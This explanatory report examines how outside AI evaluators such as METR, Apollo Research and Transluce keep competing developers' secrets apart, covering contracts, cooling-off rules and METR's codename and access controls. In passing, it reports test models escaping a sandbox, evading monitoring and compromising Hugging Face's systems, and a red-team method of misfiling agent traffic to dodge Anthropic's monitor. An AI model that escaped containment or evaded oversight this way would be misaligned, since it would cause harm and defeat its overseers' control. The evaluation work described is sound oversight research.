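# Information Barriers in AI Evaluators That See Several Competitors' Models

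## Who sees inside several competing AI companies, and what could leak?

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. Evaluators can be nonprofits, businesses or government institutes. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether it would work around its developer's controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build many of the models that evaluators test, and they compete directly with one another. Few organisations have the skill to do this work, so one evaluator can hold confidential information from several rivals at once.

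Until recently, most evaluators tested a nearly finished model remotely, over the internet. Even that required some non-public access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual access: early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it answers). Evaluators want these notes because they may contain the only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

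The argument for going further is that problems can start long before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, models being tested inside OpenAI broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), evaded the company's monitoring and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single software setting caused the agents' traffic to be misfiled, so it would probably go unmonitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without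 specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Companies will not simply publish this kind of knowledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This arrangement only works if the evaluators learn things that a competitor would like to know.

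### Who has access to whom in late 2026

METR is the clearest case of one evaluator seeing inside several competing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR assessed all four companies in the same four weeks. It wrote a private report for each company, asked each what it would allow METR to publish, and then published a single report on the industry.

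METR's access has increased since then. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They are embedded evaluators, who work inside a company's offices or systems for weeks or months. In November, OpenAI launched its own embedded programme, which also includes METR.

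OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI on the other two and complains that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same complaint, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tighter access weakens an assessment but also limits what could leak. Even so, METR is due to sample checkpoints and read training records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), in the same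 season that six METR staff have desks at Anthropic.

It is harder to tell how much the government institutes see. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI still listed both as collaborators that November. Both accounts are from 2025, so the institutes may see more or less today.

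The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is a regulator rather than an invited tester. It matters here largely because European rules create work for outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, although Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not define the "appropriate" access it calls for. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. If demand for competent evaluators grows faster than supply, more of them will serve rival companies.

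| Evaluator | Company and date | What its staff see or test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, February–March 2026; Anthropic from October 2026; OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, internal monitoring; at OpenAI, checkpoints and records from one large training run | METR; EconoTimes; Mowshowitz |
| Apollo Research (tests for deception and sabotage) | OpenAI, November 2026, six people for four months | Training checkpoints and data, test results, internal use | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
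| Transluce (nonprofit) | OpenAI, six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected internal tests | Transluce |
| Goodfire (studies model internals) | OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | The internal workings of models, and training runs | Mowshowitz |
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | Anthropic, October 2026; OpenAI used its virology test on GPT-5 in 2025 | Biological risk | Anthropic; OpenAI |
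| Accenture (consulting firm) | Anthropic, October 2026 | Named as an evaluator | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, 2025 | Early o3: cyber, chemical and biological risk, autonomy, safeguards | Future of Life Institute |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | OpenAI, 2025 | Early o3: cyber and biological risk | Future of Life Institute |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models sold in the EU | Signatories to the EU code must use outside evaluators | Charnock and colleagues |

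The real overlap is probably larger than the table shows. Under its confidentiality rules, METR keeps the name of an unreleased model's developer secret even from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share its model with outside testers but preferred not to name them.

### What an information barrier is

An information barrier is a set of rules, access controls and supervision that stops confidential information held by one part of an organisation from reaching another part. Finance long called it a "Chinese wall". A bank might use one to separate the people advising on a merger from the people trading the shares, and an evaluator would use one to separate the team that tests Company A from the team that tests Company B. Barriers are harder to apply to multi-company staff, the people cleared to see confidential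 information from more than one AI company, because the same person holds the information that the barrier is meant to keep apart.

People often confuse an information barrier with a non-disclosure agreement, which is a promise. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the evaluator agrees to keep OpenAI's information in strict confidence and to use it only for its work for OpenAI. Such a promise establishes who is at fault after a leak, but it doesn't by itself change who knows what. The two still support each other, because one of OpenAI's excerpts exempts information that the other party developed independently, through people who had no access to OpenAI's secrets, and an evaluator with a working barrier could prove that it had done so.

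Cybersecurity overlaps more with information barriers, since both rely on passwords, permissions and logs. But cybersecurity is mainly meant to keep out unauthorized people, while an information barrier has to work against colleagues who have valid logins and good intentions and share a workplace.

Independence of judgment is separate from confidentiality, and an evaluator can fail at either one alone. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the conflict-of-interest standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, because its check on employment misses pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who goes easy on the company he is assessing after it offers him four times his salary. That evaluator leaks nothing, but a job offer from one of the company's rivals would threaten both his independence and the company's secrets.

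### What a competitor would want

In an August security update, METR (2026) ranks the information it holds by sensitivity. Architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents are in the top grade, and test results and outputs from private models are one grade below. That order makes sense for protecting a client's property, but a competitor would rank the items a little differently, because some of these secrets lose their value within weeks and others keep it for a year or more.

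Training methods and architecture, the design of the model itself, would come first on almost any ranking of what could leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, an idea that cuts the computing power needed by 30 per cent is worth about four months of average progress. The study also stresses how easily these ideas spread. A good training idea may fit into one sentence, and someone can pick it up from a conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are a large file that a company can lock on a guarded server.

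Raw reasoning traces are most valuable in bulk. A rival with enough of them could train its own model to imitate the reasoning, a practice known as distillation. Even a few traces might hint at what the developer rewards in training. People can't memorize thousands of transcripts, so the risk comes mostly from leaked files.

A competitor can learn from capability results whether an expensive approach has worked. Results about a model lose most of their value on release day, when anyone can run their own tests, but results about the company stay valuable for longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate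 other AI developers". The redactions are good evidence of what Anthropic fears but weak evidence of the information's value to a rival, because Anthropic has reasons to redact generously.

A competitor that learns a release date in advance can time its own launch around it, but the information is no longer useful after the release. Release dates may interest traders more than competitors. Shares in Meta and in Google's parent company trade publicly, so an unannounced launch can be material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade.

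Knowing about a developer's incidents and unpatched weaknesses does less to help a rival build its own systems. A rival could use an undisclosed incident to win over a nervous customer. The incident may also contain a lesson that other developers should learn, so it is the only item here whose spread could do some public good. Until someone fixes it, a weakness such as the monitoring flaw at Anthropic is very useful to a criminal or a hostile state, though of little use to a law-abiding competitor.

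### How a secret gets out

The easiest leak to imagine is a deliberate one, in which an employee passes on a document for money, out of loyalty to a friend at another company, or because they believe the public should know. A barrier limits the damage by restricting what each employee sees and could therefore leak.

Slips in conversation are probably far more common. Experts the RAND team consulted rated human and procedural weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, and the team singles out casual talk as a risk that technical controls cannot address alone. METR warns its staff against even confirming that they do not have access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they do have. For example, if an evaluator denies testing for three companies but won't answer about a fourth, the listener can guess that it is testing for the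 fourth.

Information can also leak without anyone talking, through a misplaced file or a wrong permission. In May 2026, METR found that data from sensitive models had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive material. Evaluators who handle thousands of transcripts from several companies will make mistakes like this, and access controls only work if the files are labeled correctly.

In the fourth route, someone unconsciously uses what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a company's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve an agent's performance. People cannot return tacit knowledge at the end of a contract, and they may use it without noticing. The risk grows when an evaluator advises companies as well as assessing them. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI, for instance, go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who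 will use them to make improvements.

Finally, secrets could leak when staff change jobs. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a set time during which a person who has seen one company's secrets may not work for, or on, a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reasonably point out that AI companies' own employees may be able to move directly to a rival, so an evaluator under a strict cooling-off rule could in some respects be the safer person to let in. But this argument applies only to people who leave, so it doesn't address the risk from an evaluator who stays and starts assessing a competitor the next month.

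Theft by outsiders is a different risk because it requires no help from anyone inside. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. The attackers who probed METR's systems in the spring of 2026 may have been looking for access to frontier models. An internal barrier helps only indirectly, by preventing one stolen login from opening everything.

An invented case illustrates why unconscious use is the hardest of these to police. Maya works for a nonprofit evaluator. In January she spends a month inside Company A, checking whether its newest model has learned to cheat on its training tasks. She has to read the training records to do this, and she sees that A prevents most of the cheating by hiding part of the grading scheme from the model until late in the run. An engineer mentions over lunch that this also cut the computing bill by 30 per cent. In April Maya's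 employer sends her to advise Company B, whose model keeps cheating in a similar way. Without realising she is drawing on what she saw at A, she asks whether anyone has tried changing when the model sees the full grading scheme. Nobody has, and B gets the method working within two weeks.

Maya never mentioned Company A. She may not remember where the idea came from, and after ten years in the field she might well have thought of it herself. B has still gained about four months, and its model cheats less than it did, which is the kind of result evaluators are hired to get. Maya has probably broken her non-disclosure agreement, but A would have to find out and then show that the suggestion came from its records and not from her experience. Every login was legitimate, so the security logs show nothing unusual. She judged both companies honestly, so no conflict-of-interest rule applies. A barrier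 could have prevented this only by keeping Maya away from B, either permanently or until the method was out of date, and B would then have had to use an adviser who had never seen the problem solved.

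## What do agreements between AI companies and evaluators say about confidentiality?

A well-drafted contract could have kept Maya away from Company B. But the terms that AI companies and evaluators have made public mostly control what an evaluator may publish about the company it has visited. They contain much less about what the evaluator may do next at a competitor.

In November 2025, a year before it launched its embedded programme, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers could use their results for research and non-commercial publication, but only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. An unreleased model's outputs and the tester's findings about it counted as OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester who found something alarming needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. The restriction eased once OpenAI released the model. The terms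 of the agreement were also confidential, which may be why outsiders know most of these deals only from announcements.

These contracts dealt with rivals indirectly. Testers promised to use OpenAI's information only on OpenAI's work, which would rule out a suggestion like Maya's. They also had to set up and enforce procedures to minimise unauthorised use. That duty is the closest thing in the excerpts to an information barrier, but it let testers choose the procedures, and nothing in the excerpts stopped a tester from starting work for Anthropic the next day. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence expired after two years, except for trade secrets, which stayed protected for as long as they remained trade secrets. The time limit probably did OpenAI little harm, because a release date loses its value long before two years have passed and a good training method would usually qualify as a trade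 secret.

### What the companies promised in September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give evaluators more access. NPR reported that on September 12 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

The companies also made a weaker promise to the US government. Anthropic joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI made commitments under the same accord. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November pilots as meeting those commitments, and finds this plausible. The accord is much easier to meet than Altman's vow, because a company could partner with an evaluator without giving it a desk or a login.

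### Anthropic and METR

The six METR employees who started work at Anthropic in October have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace, and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

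METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, which is the central point of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Earlier contracts, such as OpenAI's in 2025, required written approval, which amounted to a veto. Anthropic does keep a redaction right, the contractual power to have specified information removed from an evaluator's report before publication. EconoTimes describes this right as covering certain sensitive findings, and Anthropic presents it as narrow.

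How much Anthropic can redact depends on what counts as sensitive. It presumably redacts for the same reasons it doesn't publish everything itself, which are the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. Commercial sensitivity could cover a lot, because almost any detail of how a company builds a leading model is useful to a rival. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment, for instance, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

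METR told its readers about those cuts and gave Anthropic's reason for them. Readers who know that the best evidence is missing can take that into account when deciding how far to trust the conclusion. The disclosure also tells competitors that the report left out something useful to them, though not what it was.

The company hardware probably protects Anthropic from its rivals more than the redaction right does. If METR's staff read Anthropic's documents only on Anthropic's machines, the documents never enter METR's systems, where a colleague who works on another company's model might open them by mistake. Charnock and colleagues count stronger security controls among the benefits of embedding for this reason. But an evaluator who spends months in the building remembers far more than one who runs remote tests for a week, so embedding makes leaks from memory more likely.

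Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's general condition for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. This protects against an evaluator who wants Anthropic to look good, but it wouldn't exclude one that owned shares in a competitor and so might profit from Anthropic's secrets.

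### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI has been more guarded. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published principles for outside assessment in September. Under these principles, a company gets time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them and may request redactions. Security researchers have long given companies a similar grace period so that criminals don't learn about a flaw before it is fixed. OpenAI also expected several assessors to review different parts of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It meant to divide the work by expertise, but this also helps protect confidential information because no single evaluator needs to see everything.

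The four pilots that followed in November differ a good deal in scope:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms or those of its successors. Apollo Research wants to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.
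- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce can read a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and can use some of its own tools.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. It sets its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as having agreed only preliminarily to a further METR assessment, of its monitoring systems.
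- **Goodfire** will study the inside of models during training and will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before they arrive, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is one of the few terms that could stop secrets passing between competitors, because OpenAI could reject someone who had just spent three months at Anthropic. The same term would also let a less scrupulous company reject the evaluators it expected to be toughest. Transluce's staff work on devices that OpenAI provides. They can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has said that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

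Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In Maya's case, an engineer revealed the size of the saving over lunch. A rule like this would make such lunches rarer, although an approved contact may reveal just as much. It would also discourage employees who wanted to raise a concern quietly.

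Apollo can't publish even what an approved contact tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or obtains a formal attestation, OpenAI's official confirmation that the statement is true. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety monitor for a weekend, Apollo could check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The arrangement protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's employees know.

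Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It considers this freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar freedom, with the added restriction that it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

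That last restriction makes commercial sense, since test results are most useful to competitors before a model's launch. But it also means that Transluce could tell the public nothing about a dangerous model that OpenAI chose never to release. This is a serious drawback, because the models in the Hugging Face incident were running inside OpenAI, and one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators is to examine models before the public can.

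Transluce can report such a finding to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. The committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Disputes about access or redactions start with Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can go to executives and then to the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. This process gives Anthropic and Google no comparable way to complain if they suspect that an evaluator has brought their secrets into OpenAI's offices.

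### The cooling-off rule

OpenAI also includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for the pilots. Of the published terms, these come closest to addressing what happens when an evaluator moves on to a competitor.

A cooling-off rule can stop an evaluator from resigning and taking a job at Anthropic, or it can stop someone who stays at METR from joining METR's Anthropic team the following month. Maya never changed employers, so only the second kind of rule would have applied to her. A company could also try to forbid an entire organisation from assessing any rival for a time. OpenAI is very unlikely to have imposed such a ban on METR, which already had six people inside Anthropic when OpenAI announced the pilots. Any cooling-off rule at METR must therefore apply to individuals, and METR could comply by sending different people to each company.

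How long the restriction lasts matters as much as what it covers. A few months would protect most launch dates, but a training method like the one Maya saw at Company A could stay useful for much longer if nobody else found it. A restriction long enough to protect such methods would make scarce evaluators unavailable for a large part of each year.

The only term Transluce lists for its own pilot that relates to competitors is OpenAI's power to screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include a cooling-off period.

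The table compares the terms. Companies probably adopted several of the measures in the fourth column for general security rather than because of competitors.

| Agreement | What the evaluator can reach | What the company can hold back | Terms that could keep rivals' secrets apart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | Early models, usually remotely | Any publication, until OpenAI approves it in writing | No use outside the job; tester must run procedures against misuse | OpenAI |
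| Anthropic and METR | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can reach | Narrow redactions, no veto | Work on company hardware | Anthropic; 春夏冬; Boero |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed areas; approved employees | Confidential evidence; employees' remarks without attestation | OpenAI's protocol on conflicts and cooling-off | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz; OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Screening of staff; on-site devices; the same protocol | Transluce; OpenAI |
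| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | Confidential information | The same protocol | Mowshowitz; NPR; OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | Confidential information | The same protocol | Mowshowitz; NPR; OpenAI |

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's pilots fell well short of Altman's vow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups could read employees' Slack messages. Von Arx considered this a serious loss because employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September vow an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

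OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI says the assets it offered include source code, model checkpoints and training data, which few outsiders had ever seen at a leading company. But assessors have to negotiate for the relevant files before they can follow up a suspicion, which employees usually don't have to do.

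During the pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had set out to examine training, testing and internal use, so this narrower scope could leave it unable to tell whether OpenAI's models act against their users. Researchers at Nightingale expected the same.

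Secrecy could justify some of these limits. An evaluator with access to all of Slack could come across product plans, customer disputes and early research ideas that have nothing to do with safety, and would still remember them when working with the next company. OpenAI didn't make this argument in the reply that NPR reported, but it is the best one for a narrow scope. Weak barriers may also do harm even if nothing ever leaks, because a company that doubts whether an evaluator can keep its secrets from competitors can reliably protect them only by showing the evaluator less.

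The length of the visits matters for similar reasons. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. Six weeks at OpenAI is far from continuous, though Transluce and OpenAI plan broader and deeper access in early 2027. A permanent posting might be easier to reconcile with confidentiality than a series of short ones, because an evaluator who stays at one company for years isn't visiting its rivals. But that evaluator would leave knowing the company extremely well, so a cooling-off period would matter much more.

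### AEF-1 and work for competitors

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to supply some of the standards that OpenAI finds missing. Its AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR included a checklist in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

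AEF-1 asks whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", as quoted by Bak-Coleman. METR answered "No" in its November assessment of Anthropic, although it had investigated an incident inside OpenAI that summer. METR evidently took "work for" to mean employment, which is the natural meaning, since it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Read literally, the question might also cover an evaluator who tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during the same period, but evaluators don't seem to read it that way. An evaluator can therefore serve several rivals at once and still answer "No".

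Bak-Coleman objects that the question covers only the present. One person on that assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer was still "No". Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't record the earlier job. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

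He raises these cases as threats to honest judgment, but they matter at least as much for secrecy, although neither is evidence that anything leaked. Staff at METR have worked with confidential information from four leading developers. When a staff member talks to Anthropic about a job, Anthropic's competitors have reason to care, even if the assessment of Anthropic was fair. The researcher who came from OpenAI poses the reverse problem, because he brought a former employee's knowledge of OpenAI to a team that was advising readers about its rivals.

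AEF-1 also leaves a gap on ownership. It bars the company whose system is under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, organisationally or financially. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity the competitor held. In Bak-Coleman's example, OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic while Anthropic controlled the one that assesses OpenAI, and neither arrangement would breach the clause on control. He contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for panels that write medical guidelines, which let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

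That medical rule would make an evaluator more independent, but it wouldn't protect confidentiality, because the expert is still in the room and hears everything. A standard aimed at leaks would have to restrict who sees the material. The clauses on competitors that Bak-Coleman quotes cover jobs, shares and control, so an evaluator could satisfy all of them while the same person read the training records of four companies.

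### Evaluators with other business

How an evaluator is funded affects what it might do with confidential information. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free model use, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce and its staff also aren't taking payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. A nonprofit on these terms may still want to be invited back, but it has no product to improve with what it learns and no paying client who would benefit.

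Other evaluators do have products or clients. Under its 2025 arrangements, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of the result, and some declined payment. Apollo Research also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, earns its money by advising other businesses, many of which are choosing between Anthropic's models and those of its competitors. An Accenture team that learned of an unannounced weakness in a Claude model could save another Accenture client a lot of money by mentioning it. Large consulting firms have long experience of keeping such teams apart, which a young nonprofit may lack, but they also have many more staff and clients whom a secret could reach.

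Goodfire is the most complicated case. It sells a platform for studying the inner workings of models, and its embedded researchers will use that platform on OpenAI's training runs. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still owns its stake, one of OpenAI's closest competitors part-owns a company that is helping OpenAI debug its models. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't forbid the work, and that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small shareholder with no board seat may learn little beyond what is in the company's accounts. The platform poses a less obvious risk, because Goodfire's engineers will naturally improve it based on what works at OpenAI, and other customers will then get the improvements.

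Mowshowitz relays a report by *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it believed it could be more valuable on its own. A sale would have made Goodfire's researchers OpenAI employees, and they would have brought whatever they remembered about Goodfire's other customers.

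## How do evaluators keep companies' secrets apart, and what has gone wrong?

In its 2025 contracts, OpenAI left testers to choose their own procedures for protecting its information. METR has published fairly detailed information on how it tries to keep several developers' secrets apart. This consists of an account of its procedures, an auditor's report on some of them, and a description of two security incidents in 2026.

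### An unreleased model at METR

When a developer lets METR test a model before launch, METR first generates an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", the example it gave when it described the system in February 2026. Staff then use the codename in every message, document and conversation, even when both speakers know which model they mean, and they avoid naming the developer too. This is harder than using the codename only in risky settings, but people who switch back and forth will eventually say the real name in front of the wrong person.

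METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within METR. At the restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know what the model codenamed playful-panda can do, who built it and when METR will test it. The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so staff don't have to remember how confidential something is. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing, and METR controls the membership of each channel centrally.

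Only the assigned researchers can send prompts to playful-panda or read its answers. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. METR publishes the agents it uses for testing, and its core team can see the code that analyses the results, so a change made for playful-panda in the shared version could tip off colleagues. For instance, it could reveal that some model now needs much longer time limits.

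Access controls don't stop staff from talking, so METR also trains them to handle questions. Every new employee has one-to-one training with live mock questioning, and the confidentiality policy provides standard replies. Staff may compare two developers' models using public results, but METR asks them not to say that no lab has anything close to being able to do some task. A listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could take that remark as information about all of them, rather than as an ordinary opinion.

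The policy also lists ways staff can reveal secrets unintentionally. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room, and the room may have thin walls. METR also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge of the topic, since a confident forecast from someone who has tested playful-panda would be a strong hint.

METR staff flag possible confidentiality lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong, and publicly recognises people within the organisation who handle secrets carefully. Encouraging staff to report lapses is sensible because the person who let something slip is often the only one who knows, and they are less likely to admit it if they expect punishment.

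These measures are well suited to keeping playful-panda from colleagues who never worked on it, but they do much less about colleagues who did. METR's published description contains no rule against a researcher finishing with playful-panda in March and joining the evaluation of a competitor's model in April. METR may have such a rule, since it describes its policy only at a high level, but a strict one would be hard to keep. METR had only about 30 staff in 2025, including its policy and operations teams, so permanently separate groups of researchers for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would each have been tiny.

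### What METR's auditor checked

METR also has a SOC 2 Type I report, a standard report in which an accounting firm examines how an organisation protects the data it handles. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains an opinion that Insight Assurance, a Florida firm, signed in December 2025. The firm concluded that METR had described its system fairly and that the controls it described were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025.

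The opinion covers the design of the controls as of a single day. Insight Assurance concluded that the controls would give reasonable assurance if they "operated effectively", but didn't test whether they did. METR's controls include a quarterly review of who has access to what. For a Type I report, the auditor asks whether such a review would catch people with access they no longer need. For the more demanding Type II report, the auditor would also ask for records showing that METR carried out the reviews over a period of months.

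METR's report also covers only the security criteria of the SOC 2 framework. It leaves out the separate criteria for confidentiality, which is what a developer with competitors would care about most. Many security controls also restrict access to confidential files, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. METR says in its system description that it has used codenames, information silos, short retention periods and extra encryption to protect collaborators' data. But most of the controls it lists are ones any careful software company would have, such as background checks, encrypted laptops and vulnerability scans.

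According to the report, METR allows itself three days to remove a departing employee's access. That is probably fine as ordinary security for most departures, but it is a long time for a barrier between competitors if the employee is leaving to join a developer whose rivals METR tests.

The report therefore shows that an independent auditor found METR's security system sound on paper, but it doesn't show whether METR's staff follow the system or keep one developer's secrets out of their work on another's models.

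### Apollo Research, Transluce and the UK institute

OpenAI designed most of the protections that Apollo Research and Transluce described for their OpenAI pilots, such as company devices and approved contacts. These measures are meant to protect OpenAI, and they do not protect another developer whose secrets the same evaluators may already know.

The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of METR's codenames in public. In May 2024, under its earlier name, it published test results for five models and labelled the models by colour instead of naming them, so readers couldn't tell which developer's model had done badly. This practice concerns publication, so it isn't evidence of how the institute separates the teams that test different companies' models.

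### Four companies in one report

METR's information barriers were harder to maintain for its Frontier Risk Report than for a single evaluation. METR wanted to judge the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It needed to draw general conclusions from all four companies without revealing any company's secrets to the others.

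After METR wrote its private reports, each company could have any of its own non-public details removed or made anonymous, and METR wrote the public report from what remained. A week before publication, METR sent all the participants a draft. They could comment, and METR made small changes for accuracy, but they had no right to approve the report.

The arrangement protects well against leaks through the published text, because each company checks its own information before competitors can read it. Anonymity is weaker protection. If METR writes that one of four companies has had a certain problem, the public has four candidates, but each of the other participants can rule itself out and has only three. A participant that already knows something about its competitors might be able to identify the company.

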